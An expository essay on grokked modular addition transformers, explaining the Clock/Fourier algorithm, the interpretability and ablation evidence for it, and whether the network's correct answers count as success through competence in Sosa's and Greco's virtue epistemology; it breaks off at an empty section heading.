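# Grokked modular addition networks as a test case for success through competence

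## Modular addition, grokking and success through competence

A grokked modular addition network is a small neural network that has learned to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It began to answer unfamiliar sums correctly only long after it had fitted its training data. Researchers study such networks because the task is small enough to test every possible input, and because researchers have worked out in unusual detail how the networks compute their answers.

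Both features bear on the distinction between success through competence and success through luck. The distinction comes from virtue epistemology, an approach to the theory of knowledge that starts from the abilities and character of the knower. A skilled archer and a blindfolded passer-by may both hit a target, but only the archer's hit comes from skill. The same distinction can be drawn among a neural network's correct answers, and grokked modular addition networks may be the clearest case of a network that succeeds through competence.

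### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 10 + 4 = 14 and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Here 12 is the modulus, but any positive whole number can be used. The experiments described below mostly use 113, so the numbers run from 0 to 112, and counting starts again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13, so the answer modulo 113 is 13.

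The whole task fits in a table with 113 rows and 113 columns, or 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. Each row contains every possible answer exactly once, so a network that guessed at random, or always gave the same answer, would be right about once in 113 attempts, a little under 1% of the time.

### The network and its training

The networks are transformers, the type of neural network on which large language models also rely. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described the version that has become the standard example, and the sum above can illustrate how that version works.

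The input consists of three tokens: 55, 71 and an equals sign. The network receives 55 as a list of zeros with a one in a single place, so nothing in the input marks 55 as larger than 54, or as nearer to 56 than to 3. A table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a list of 128 numbers called its embedding. The network then adds a second learned list that depends on the token's position. Any order or spacing the numbers have inside the network has to come from training the embeddings.

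Attention, the next stage, moves information between places in the row. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads forms a weighted mixture of the information at the three places, with weights that depend on the tokens. This brings information about 55 and 71 together in one place. The result passes to the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains 512 simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Replacing negative sums with zero lets the layer combine the two numbers in ways that a plain weighted sum cannot. A final set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit, so it gets this sum right if the logit for 13 exceeds the other 112.

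All the weights start at random values, and training changes them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the right answers. The loss is high when the right answer gets a low probability and close to zero when it gets a probability near one. At each step, the training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only where that keeps the loss down. This favours solutions that need smaller weights.

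Researchers train the network on only some of the pairs and keep the rest, the held-out pairs, for testing. They test on held-out pairs because a network could score perfectly on its training pairs by memorization, that is, by storing the answer to each pair in a way that doesn't help with any other pair.

### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network can move well beyond memorizing its training pairs, even after it gets all of them right. They trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the blanks in tables for a dozen or so operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations. They compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle. As in the later experiments, the network received each element as an abstract symbol. They point out that multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime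 p and addition modulo p − 1 are therefore the same task to the network, up to a renaming of the symbols.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to reach the same level. They called this late rise "grokking".

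The run was deliberately extreme, with weight decay switched off and the training budget extended tenfold to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within its budget. With more data, accuracy on training and held-out pairs tended to rise together. For permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments tried.

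Networks did not generalize on every table. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed to do so within the training budget even with 95% of the table in the training set. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had in effect memorized their data. This failure shows that a transformer of the same design, trained in the same way, can fit its training pairs and learn nothing beyond them. By contrast, when Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, they found the numbers arranged in a circle.

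Nanda and colleagues trained a simpler, one-layer network on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) for training and the rest for testing. The network processed the entire training set at every step, so one step is also one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while held-out accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and the researchers continued training to 40,000. The same pattern appeared from five different random starting points, and with other prime moduli and other versions of the architecture. It did not appear in their networks without weight decay or some comparable regularization, whereas the million-step run of 2022 had used none. Weight decay therefore seems to produce grokking reliably, but grokking does not always require it.

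Research on grokking remains active. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of metrics used to study the internal representations of grokked networks, lists work on early-warning signs of grokking and on "anti-grokking", a late collapse of generalization.

### The archer

To say what kind of success the late, correct answers are, one needs an account of success through competence. The most widely discussed account comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began virtue epistemology as a distinct movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes his 2007 model, which assesses any performance that has an aim in three respects. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit (skilful) if it manifests the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

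A performance is apt only if it succeeds because of the performer's skill. Suppose a good archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back into the bullseye. The shot was skilful and accurate, but it was not apt, because the winds explain the hit. An apt shot need not be safe, however. In Sosa's view, a shot that hits through the archer's competence is apt even if a ruinous gust nearly arose, or if someone nearly drugged her before the competition. This suggests that a trained network's answers do not stop being apt merely because a shorter training run or a smaller training set would have left the network unable to give them.

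Sosa extends the model to belief. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it manifests intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He identifies knowledge with apt belief. Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified belief that is true by luck, show why the "because" matters. Suppose Mary glances into her living room, mistakes her husband's brother for her husband, and believes that her husband is in the room. Her husband is in fact there, asleep in a chair she cannot see. Mary's eyesight and memory are good, but they are not why her belief is true.

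According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa's model covers unintentional performances with an aim, such as a heartbeat, as well as intentional ones such as ballet. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa says that the aims can be functional. His example is perceptual systems, which aim to represent the surroundings accurately without anyone intending it. His account can be tried on a neural network only because it covers unintentional performances.

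### Competence and its parts

Sosa defines a competence as "a disposition, one with a basis resident in the competent agent". In suitably normal conditions, it makes the success of the performances that issue from it certain or highly likely. The disposition is what the performer would do across a range of occasions, and the basis is whatever in the performer accounts for that pattern. A record of correct answers is evidence of the disposition, but getting evidence about the basis requires examining the performer's internal workings.

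Sosa later divided a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. A review of his book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the division with driving. The seat is the part of the competence in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which the driver keeps even while asleep or drunk. To use it, the driver must also be in the right shape, which means awake, sober and alert. The situation is the outward circumstances, such as the road surface and the light.

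The division into seat, shape and situation applies easily to the network. The seat would be the trained weights. The network would be in proper shape when it runs with those weights intact and no researcher is removing or replacing part of its computation. The proper situation would be an input of the right form, two of the 113 number tokens followed by an equals sign.

On this account, not every reliable disposition is a competence. The review reports Sosa's view that the relevant shapes and situations must first be selected, and that the selection reflects what a community cares about. For example, we don't judge drivers by how well they would drive drunk or under water. For the network, researchers make this selection when they choose a task and a table. The choice isn't entirely arbitrary, because addition modulo 113 is a well-defined function whether or not anyone trains a network on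 it. But calling the disposition a competence still involves a human standard as well as a fact about weights.

### Ability and credit

John Greco, another leading virtue epistemologist, holds a closely related view. His central thesis in *Knowledge as success from ability* (2012) is that knowledge is a kind of success from ability. Success from ability is the broader category, and *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009) describes knowledge as an instance of this "more general and familiar normative kind". We can therefore ask whether a network's answer is a success from ability without first deciding whether the network believes or knows anything, just as we can ask this about a goalkeeper's save.

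Greco ties success from ability to credit. In *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2004), he argues that to attribute knowledge to someone is to give that person credit for getting things right. Credit commonly suggests praise, and Jennifer Lackey objected that some knowledge comes too easily for the knower to deserve credit, as when a visitor learns the way to a landmark by asking the first passer-by. Riggs replied in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009) by separating two senses of the word: praiseworthiness and attributability. In the second sense, a success is creditable to an agent if it is attributable to that agent, as an agent, and to that extent not a matter of luck.

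His examples show how much the two can differ. A man who puts on his brown shoes instead of his black ones deserves neither praise nor blame, but the choice is plainly his own doing. A chess Grand Master who beats his nine-year-old child on the day the child learns the game wins through his own ability but deserves little or no praise. Priest, writing on credit and risk, quotes Greco as recognizing the same ambiguity in the word "creditable". Sosa (2026) likewise separates the study of knowledge from intellectual ethics by analyzing the credit due for successful attempts. In what follows, "creditable" means attributable to the performer's competence. An addition network's success could be creditable in this sense even if no one had reason to admire the network.

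Attributability is a matter of degree. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio describe, and go on to criticize, a picture that they find behind much of virtue epistemology. Responsibility for a success is divided like a cake between the performer's competence and other factors, including luck. The success is creditable without qualification if competence gets a large enough slice. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the slices. Greco looks to whether the ability is a salient part of the causal explanation, which varies with the interests of whoever is asking. Riggs agrees that the ability's causal prominence matters but thinks judgements of salience are too obscure, and too dependent on interests, to support the theory. Other critics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, complain that no one has adequately explained what it is to succeed "because of"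 a competence. This complaint is hard to answer in the case of people, since the exercise of an ability is mostly hidden. A small network offers a better chance of answering it, since every number inside the network can be inspected.

### The argument

The case for treating grokked modular addition as success through competence has five steps. It is a reconstruction and does not appear in any of the works named above. It combines experimental results on small transformers with a theory that philosophers developed for archers, drivers and knowers.

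1. The trained network has a stable basis for adding correctly modulo P.
2. Its correct answers on held-out pairs come from that basis.
3. Neither memory nor chance explains those answers.
4. Success of that kind is creditable to the performer's competence.
5. Researchers can check steps 1 to 3 more fully for this network than for other networks, so it is the clearest case of a neural network succeeding through competence.

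Step 1 is partly secured because the weights stop changing once training ends, so the same pair always produces the same logits. But a stored list of answers is just as stable, and the step also needs a basis for *adding*. For that, the argument relies on the finding of Nanda and colleagues that their network adds numbers as angles on circles. The step applies to a network with its weights fixed at some point after grokking. It does not imply that the ability would survive further training, and reports of "anti-grokking" are a reason not to assume so.

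The second step corresponds to Sosa's "because". A network might contain a sound method of addition and still produce a given answer some other way, just as the good archer's arrow reached the bullseye because of two gusts. This could happen here because the network fitted all its training pairs before it could answer held-out ones, and remnants of memorization may share the weights with the method. To support step 2, researchers have to intervene on the computation and see what the answers depend on. Nanda and colleagues did this by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation. When they removed the components that the method uses, accuracy fell to chance.

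Simple counting does much to establish step 3. The standard experiment has about 8,940 held-out pairs. Blind guessing would get about 79 of them right, and the network gets nearly all of them right. Memory could explain some of these successes, because addition does not depend on order. A network that had stored the answer to 71 + 55 and ignored order could answer 55 + 71 without having trained on it, and Power and colleagues remark that transformers can easily learn to ignore order. If the training pairs are a random 30% of the table, roughly 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image among them. Stored answers could then account for about a third of the held-out successes, but not the rest. Near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs thus rules out memory as the general explanation, but it does not establish how the network arrives at any particular answer, especially for a pair from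 its training set.

Step 4 is different because it is a philosophical premise, which no experiment on the network could establish. Its truth depends on what a performer has to be like. Sosa's heartbeat example suggests an undemanding standard. Riggs's standard is harder for a network to meet. His definition contains the words "as an agent", and he explains that an outcome is accidental for someone to the extent that he or she did not mean to bring it about. He allows for habits and trained reflexes, such as those of a good driver in an emergency, and accepts that the intention behind them may lie far back in their development. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because it is unclear whether anything in a trained network's history could play the part of that intention, other than the intentions of the people who trained it.

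Step 5 compares this network with others, so it depends on the state of research as well as on the network. Someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5 by pointing to another network that is understood equally well. Someone could also accept that steps 1 to 3 are unusually easy to check here and still doubt the conclusion, because "clearest case" can mean more than one thing.

### Two readings of "paradigm case"

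Philosophers often call the clearest case of a concept a paradigm case, but the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It may mean the case in which there is least room for doubt that the concept applies, or it may mean the fullest or most typical case, which displays everything the concept involves and which other cases resemble to varying degrees. A case can fit the first meaning without fitting the second. For example, when a beginner hits a large target from two paces in a windless hall, with cameras on every side, there may be excellent evidence that skill produced the hit, but few people would choose that shot to teach someone what archery is.

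Step 5 supports only the first reading, because it depends on how fully researchers can check the other steps. The second reading would need further argument, and parts of Sosa's account count against it. In the interview with Marshall, he observes that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away might be superbly reliable, but that this "would be an unimpressive competence", because a competence has breadth as well as reliability. A network that handles 12,769 inputs and cannot represent a number above 112 is similarly narrow.

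Sosa also ranks successes by whether the performer judges the risk well. A hunter whose apt shot is also well chosen, given the distance, the light and her own skill, achieves more than one who merely hits through dexterity. Sometimes the right choice is not to shoot. The addition network has no such choice, because it produces a highest-scoring answer to every input, like an archer in a competition who has to shoot when her turn comes. Its answers can therefore be at most apt, the lower of Sosa's two grades, and not "fully apt". This is compatible with the best-evidenced reading, on which the competence that researchers have most reason to attribute to a neural network can be narrow and unreflective.

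## The learned algorithm as the basis of the competence

Step 1 of the argument requires a basis for adding. Nanda and colleagues claimed to find one in their one-layer network, an algorithm they called "Fourier multiplication". *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the Clock algorithm, to distinguish it from another circle-based method that some similar networks learn. Whether step 1 holds depends on what this algorithm can do and how good the evidence is that the network runs it.

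### Addition as rotation

The Clock algorithm places the numbers 0 to 112 at equal intervals around a circle. On the simplest such circle, each step from one number to the next is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding 55 and 71 means turning 55 steps from zero and then another 71. The total of 126 steps is one full turn plus 13 steps, so the rotation ends at 13. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, the network needs no separate operation to divide by 113 and keep the remainder.

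The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. At frequency k, each step is k/113 of a turn, so the full set goes round k times. No two numbers share a position, because 113 is prime. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same arrangement in opposite directions, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed most closely used five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they called its key frequencies.

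A network works with lists of numbers, so it has to hold each position as a pair of coordinates. On a circle of radius 1, the horizontal coordinate of a point is the cosine of its angle and the vertical coordinate is the sine. If w stands for the size of one step (2πk/113 in radians), the algorithm has four stages:

1. The embedding matrix turns the first number, a, into cos wa and sin wa, and the second number, b, into cos wb and sin wb, at each key frequency.
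2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry: cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. The final weights score each candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c). This amounts to turning back from the sum by c steps and measuring how close that comes to the starting point.
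4. The same weights add up the scores from all the key frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The paper misprints the first identity in stage 2 when it first describes the algorithm. It gives the first product as cos wa · cos wa, but the second factor should be cos wb, as it is later in the paper.

Stage 3 is easier for a network than stage 2 because it needs only a weighted sum. The score cos w(a + b − c) equals cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc, and for any given candidate c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that training can build into the final weights. Stage 2 has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most of a network's operations only add.

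Attention is one way to multiply, because the weights a head applies to information from the tokens depend on the tokens themselves. In the 2023 network, each head gave the first number a weight close to 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb) at a single key frequency, where α and β are constants. The second number received almost all the remaining weight. In the simplified case where β is zero and the head carries only cosines, its output is the average of cos wa and cos wb, plus α(cos wa − cos wb)². Expanding the square gives a term in cos wa · cos wb, which the first identity requires, and two squared terms that the identity doesn't use.

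Two of the four heads worked roughly in this way, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two carried all five frequencies, and their weights on the first number added up to almost exactly one whatever the inputs were. Their varying parts cancelled out, so together they only strengthened the signal from the embeddings. The products at the other three frequencies therefore had to come from the MLP layer.

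He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how an MLP layer can produce the coordinates that the algorithm needs, using networks without attention. Much of their theory uses neurons that square their input instead of the usual kind. A neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the total produces the term 2 cos wa · cos wb, which equals cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b). The first part is the needed coordinate and the second is noise. In their trained networks, neurons with the same frequency had waves whose starting angles were spread evenly round the circle. When the output weights combine these neurons, the needed parts reinforce each other and much of the noise cancels, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. Their networks differ from the 2023 transformer, so this shows how an MLP layer can compute the coordinates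 but does not prove that the transformer's layer computes them in the same way.

### Adding 55 and 71

The sum 55 + 71 shows the stages at work. At k = 14, the number 55 lies 14 × 55 = 770 small steps from zero, where a small step is 1/113 of a turn. Taking away six full turns leaves 92. In the same way, 71 lies at 90. The cosines of these two positions are 0.392 and 0.288, and the sines are −0.920 and −0.958. The first identity gives 0.392 × 0.288 − 0.920 × 0.958 = −0.768 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives −0.640 for the sine. These are the coordinates of position 69, which is where 13 lies on this circle, since 14 × 13 = 182 = 113 + 69. (The misprinted identity would give −0.727 for the cosine, which is wrong.)

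The table shows the same sum at all five key frequencies, with positions in small steps. The last three columns give the scores of the right answer, its two neighbours, and the two highest-scoring wrong answers.

| k | Position of 55 | Position of 71 | Position of the sum | Score of 13 | Score of 12 and 14 | Score of 29 and 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 92 | 90 | 69 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
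| 35 | 4 | 112 | 3 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 108 | 86 | 81 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 50 | 44 | 94 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 35 | 76 | 111 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | | | | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

With equal weights on the five frequencies, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score about −1.97, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59. In the real network, the signals at k = 42 and k = 52 were about one and a half times as strong as the other three.

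### Why the network needs several frequencies

On a single circle with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. An exact calculation on this circle alone would get every sum right, but a trained network's calculations are approximate, and a small error could erase a lead of about 0.0015.

Such a narrow lead also makes the loss hard to reduce. Each extra unit of difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. To make the highest-scoring wrong answer a thousand times less probable than the right one, a network using only k = 1 would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500, while a network using the five key frequencies would have to multiply them by only about 3. Multiplying by thousands requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

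A single circle with a higher frequency would not solve the problem. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain that a higher frequency sharpens the peak at the right answer but also produces more peaks. At k = 2, for example, 13 leads 12 and 14 by slightly more, but 69 and 70, on the far side of the number range, score 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places two wrong answers exactly 1/113 of the circle from the right one. At k = 14, they are 5 and 21, each eight away from 13.

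Combining frequencies works because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with the same key frequencies. Answers eight away from the right one score 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the second frequency almost exactly cancels their score. Answers sixteen away score high at both, but adding k = 52 lowers their total because they score −0.65 there (the paper prints −0.56). Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. Physicists call this constructive interference, in which waves add up to a high peak only where their crests coincide.

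### Evidence from inspecting the network

The arithmetic shows that a network could add in this way. Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence that their network did, three of them mainly from examining its weights and activations after training.

The first evidence comes from periodic patterns in the network. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves and measures the strength of each. A transform of the embedding matrix found appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and five of those were the key frequencies. The attention weights and neuron activations also varied periodically with the inputs. In the logits, only twenty of the possible wave components across the table of inputs were significant, and these were the products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

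Training a classifier does not always produce circles like these. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity of research on modular addition and notes that it contradicts the prediction of neural collapse, a theory about how trained classifiers arrange their classes. The theory predicts an arrangement with P − 1 dimensions, which would be 112 for this network, whereas a circle takes up two.

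The second line of evidence concerns the output map, the weights that turn the activity of the 512 neurons into 113 logits. The map drew almost entirely on ten independent patterns of neuron activity, out of a possible 113, giving it an approximate rank of 10. These patterns were a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When the researchers rebuilt the map from them alone, the part left over was under 0.55% of the size of the original.

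The neurons supplied ten signals, a cosine and a sine at each of five frequencies. The cosine signal at k = 14 was 44.6 cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 sin wa · sin wb, plus smaller terms. The coefficients of the two products are nearly equal and opposite, as the angle-addition identity requires. For each of the ten signals, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across inputs. A weighted sum of the five scores cos w(a + b − c) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

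*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied this method of reading off the identities to a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model had been trained on sums whose numbers appeared as pictures, and the analysis again found periodic features that combined according to trigonometric identities.

The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a polynomial of degree at most two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. When the researchers grouped these neurons by frequency, each group, such as the 44 neurons for k = 14, affected the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its own frequency. The network thus handled the five circles largely in parallel, in separate groups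 of neurons. The remaining 79 neurons fit this description less well.

The presence of waves in the logits is not good evidence for the Clock algorithm, because any logits that depend only on a + b − c can be written as a sum of waves, whatever method produced them. Even the logits of a perfect lookup table, with one score for right answers and a lower one for all wrong answers, would contain all 56 frequencies in equal strength. Better evidence is that the network's logits consist almost entirely of five frequencies, and that the same five appear in the embeddings, the neurons and the output map.

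Periodic patterns alone may not show exactly which algorithm a network has learned. In a later experiment, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained a network of nearly the same design on addition modulo 113, but restricted most of its weights to −1 and +1. A few key frequencies again stood out in the embeddings, but with more noise around them, and single-frequency formulas described the neurons less well. Li concluded that the network had learned a similar Fourier-based algorithm, but acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of exactly which one.

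### Evidence from changing the network

The fourth line of evidence comes from ablations. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation, or replaced them with the values the algorithm would produce, and measured the loss again. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
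| Replacing the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keeping only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activity | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keeping only the ten patterns that the output map draws on | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Removing those ten patterns | 5.27 |
| Switching off the attention heads | 24.3 |

The researchers also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, whereas removing any other did no harm. Only the choice of frequency differed between these tests, so if altering the logits were enough to raise the loss, removing the other frequencies should have raised it too.

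When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies from the logits, keeping only 40 of the 12,769 wave components, the loss fell by 70%. This improvement was small in absolute terms, since the network already gave the right answer a probability very close to one. The more important result is that the network's accuracy did not depend on the components they removed.

The most informative test in the table kept only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activity. The Clock algorithm implies that these waves carry the answer and that the rest of the activity is dispensable. The test could have contradicted this, but the loss fell by 77%. Two other results are less informative. Switching off the attention heads ruined performance, but it would do so for any method that needs the heads to bring the two numbers together, including one that looks up the answer in memory. Removing the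 ten patterns was also bound to ruin performance, because the output map uses almost nothing else.

Zhong and colleagues provide an independent check. They trained a standard one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, then reduced its embeddings to the six directions in which they varied most, which together form three circles. The network still got every sum right.

### Correlation and intervention

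The first three lines of evidence are correlations, except for one test in which the researchers replaced the logits with the five-wave formula and the loss fell. They show that patterns in the weights and activations match those the algorithm would produce. The ablations are interventions, which show what happens to the answers when researchers change those patterns. A claim of competence needs both kinds of evidence, because we have to identify the basis of the successes and show that they come from it.

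The network contains an example of why correlation is not enough. Its embedding matrix had six strong frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. The sixth contributed little or nothing to the answers, yet someone who looked only at the embeddings would have had as much reason to include it in the network's method as to include some of the others.

Beckmann and Queloz make the same point about large language models. Suppose a pattern inside a model appears when, and only when, the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Following recent work on representation in such models, they hold that the pattern represents the bridge only if it also helps cause what the model says about the bridge, in a way that explains the model's success. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by artificially strengthening such a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which then brought conversations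 on any topic back to the bridge. If correlations were the only evidence, the addition network might still be like Sosa's archer with the two gusts.

Interventions can show that a part is necessary without showing what it does, as when switching off the attention heads severely impairs performance. The ablations of the key frequencies are more informative because the earlier analysis had already explained what those frequencies do. The ablation results matched its predictions about which parts should matter and which should not.

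### What kind of basis the network has

Together, these results give good reason to accept step 1 for the finished 2023 network. The algorithm is a basis for adding rather than for recalling particular sums, because it stores a position for each number and combines any two positions in the same way. This explains how the network can add a pair that was not in its training data. Each number occurs in 225 of the 12,769 possible pairs, so a random 30% of the table contains about 68 pairs that include 55 and about 68 that include 71. Training can therefore fix the positions of both numbers even if no training pair contains both.

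The ablations show that much of what the trained weights compute makes no difference to the answers, so the competence is better attributed to a circuit, the part of the network that carries out the learned algorithm, than to the weights as a whole. The circuit runs from the embeddings at five frequencies, through the attention heads and the groups of neurons, to ten patterns in the output map.

Some version of the algorithm also appears in other training runs. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and each used its own three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowered it. The researchers also varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data, and found some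 version of the algorithm in every network that trained with weight decay and generalized. However, the algorithm's formula did not always fit closely. It explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits of a network that trained on 80% of the table and used just two key frequencies.

Even in the main network, the algorithm is an approximate description, leaving about 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained and fitting 79 neurons poorly. This need not count against the network's competence. A driver's skill has to account for the car's staying on the road, but not for every movement of her hands. The ablations suggest that the algorithm likewise accounts for the network's success, since removing what it does not describe left performance intact or slightly improved it.

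Which algorithm the network learns is more open to dispute than whether its competence has a basis. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice", partly because the input to each first-layer neuron looks like a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, without products. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both the Clock and its rival. If these critics are right, the account of stage 2 needs revision. But their objection concerns the neurons' inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues found the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs and showed by ablation that the answers depend on those waves. Step 1 requires a stable basis for adding, and a network that reaches the angle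 of the sum another way still has one.

Beckmann and Queloz go further and count the same circuit as a case of "principled understanding", because it replaces a collection of separate sums with the rule that connects them. Step 1 does not depend on this claim, since the circuit can be the basis of a competence in Sosa's sense whether or not the network understands addition.

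## When a correct answer comes from the algorithm and when from memory

The Clock algorithm gives the network a way to add, but steps 2 and 3 of the argument are about its individual answers. Those steps hold only if the network's correct answers on held-out pairs come from the algorithm, not from memory or chance.

### Having a skill and succeeding through it

Suppose a skilled archer shoots straight at the target, but a dog catches the arrow in flight and drops it on the bullseye. The archer used her skill and the arrow ended up where she wanted it, but her skill doesn't explain the hit. Greene takes this example from Pritchard and colleagues in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?* and points out that archery involves coping with wind but not with dogs.

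The archer's skill is even among the causes of the hit, since without her shot the dog would have had nothing to catch. Sosa accepts that this is not enough for her to earn credit for the hit. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling report in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that, on his view, a success can derive from a competence "deviantly, by luck". The performer earns credit only if the success manifests the competence, meaning that it comes about through the use of the competence and not merely alongside it.

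Greene argues that a lucky event along the way doesn't always cancel the credit. In one example, an archer shoots through a tunnel with a fan on each side, knowing that each fan has a 10% chance of switching on. He shoots straight because the arrow will hit if neither fan starts (81% of the time) or if both start and cancel each other out (1%). If both start, the arrow follows much the same path as in Sosa's case of the two gusts, but Greene credits this hit to skill because the archer allowed for that possibility when he chose his shot.

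The tunnel case is relevant because addition networks also rely on errors that cancel out. Neurons that square their inputs produce unwanted waves, which largely cancel across the layer. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows that the remainder shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons. In a pair of neurons, one might push the scores away from the right answer and the other push them back, like the two gusts. But the cancellation happens on every sum because of how the weights are arranged, so it is part of the competence and not a coincidence, even though the network, unlike Greene's archer, doesn't foresee anything.

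### Four kinds of correct answer

The network of Nanda and colleagues can give a right answer for different reasons at different points in its training.

| Correct answer | Stage of training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early training pair | The network has fitted its training data but has not formed the algorithm | Memory alone |
| Midway training pair | The algorithm has formed and the stored answers remain | Memory and the algorithm, either of which would suffice |
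| Early held-out pair | Held-out accuracy has not yet risen | Luck |
| Late held-out pair | Held-out accuracy has risen | The algorithm |

An early correct answer on a held-out pair is lucky if nothing in the network's weights connects those two numbers with their sum. Because the weights are fixed, the network does not guess at random, and the one-in-113 rate for uniform guessing is only a benchmark. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97 that got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, less than half the rate for guessing, yet an algorithm recovered from their weights got 95.8% right. If a failing network can contain that much of the algorithm, the algorithm may contribute to some of its few correct answers.

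Early in training, the network answers training pairs correctly through recall, not luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers such as Sosa and Greco count memory among the intellectual virtues, alongside perception. A network that reliably gives the stored answer to a training pair may therefore succeed through a competence, though one in recall rather than addition. Buhr and colleagues argue that judgements of aptness depend heavily on how we describe the performance. The network's answer to 55 + 71 may be apt if we describe it as recalling an item from its training data, but if we describe it as adding the two numbers, the answer is right for a reason unrelated to addition.

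### When memory and the algorithm both suffice

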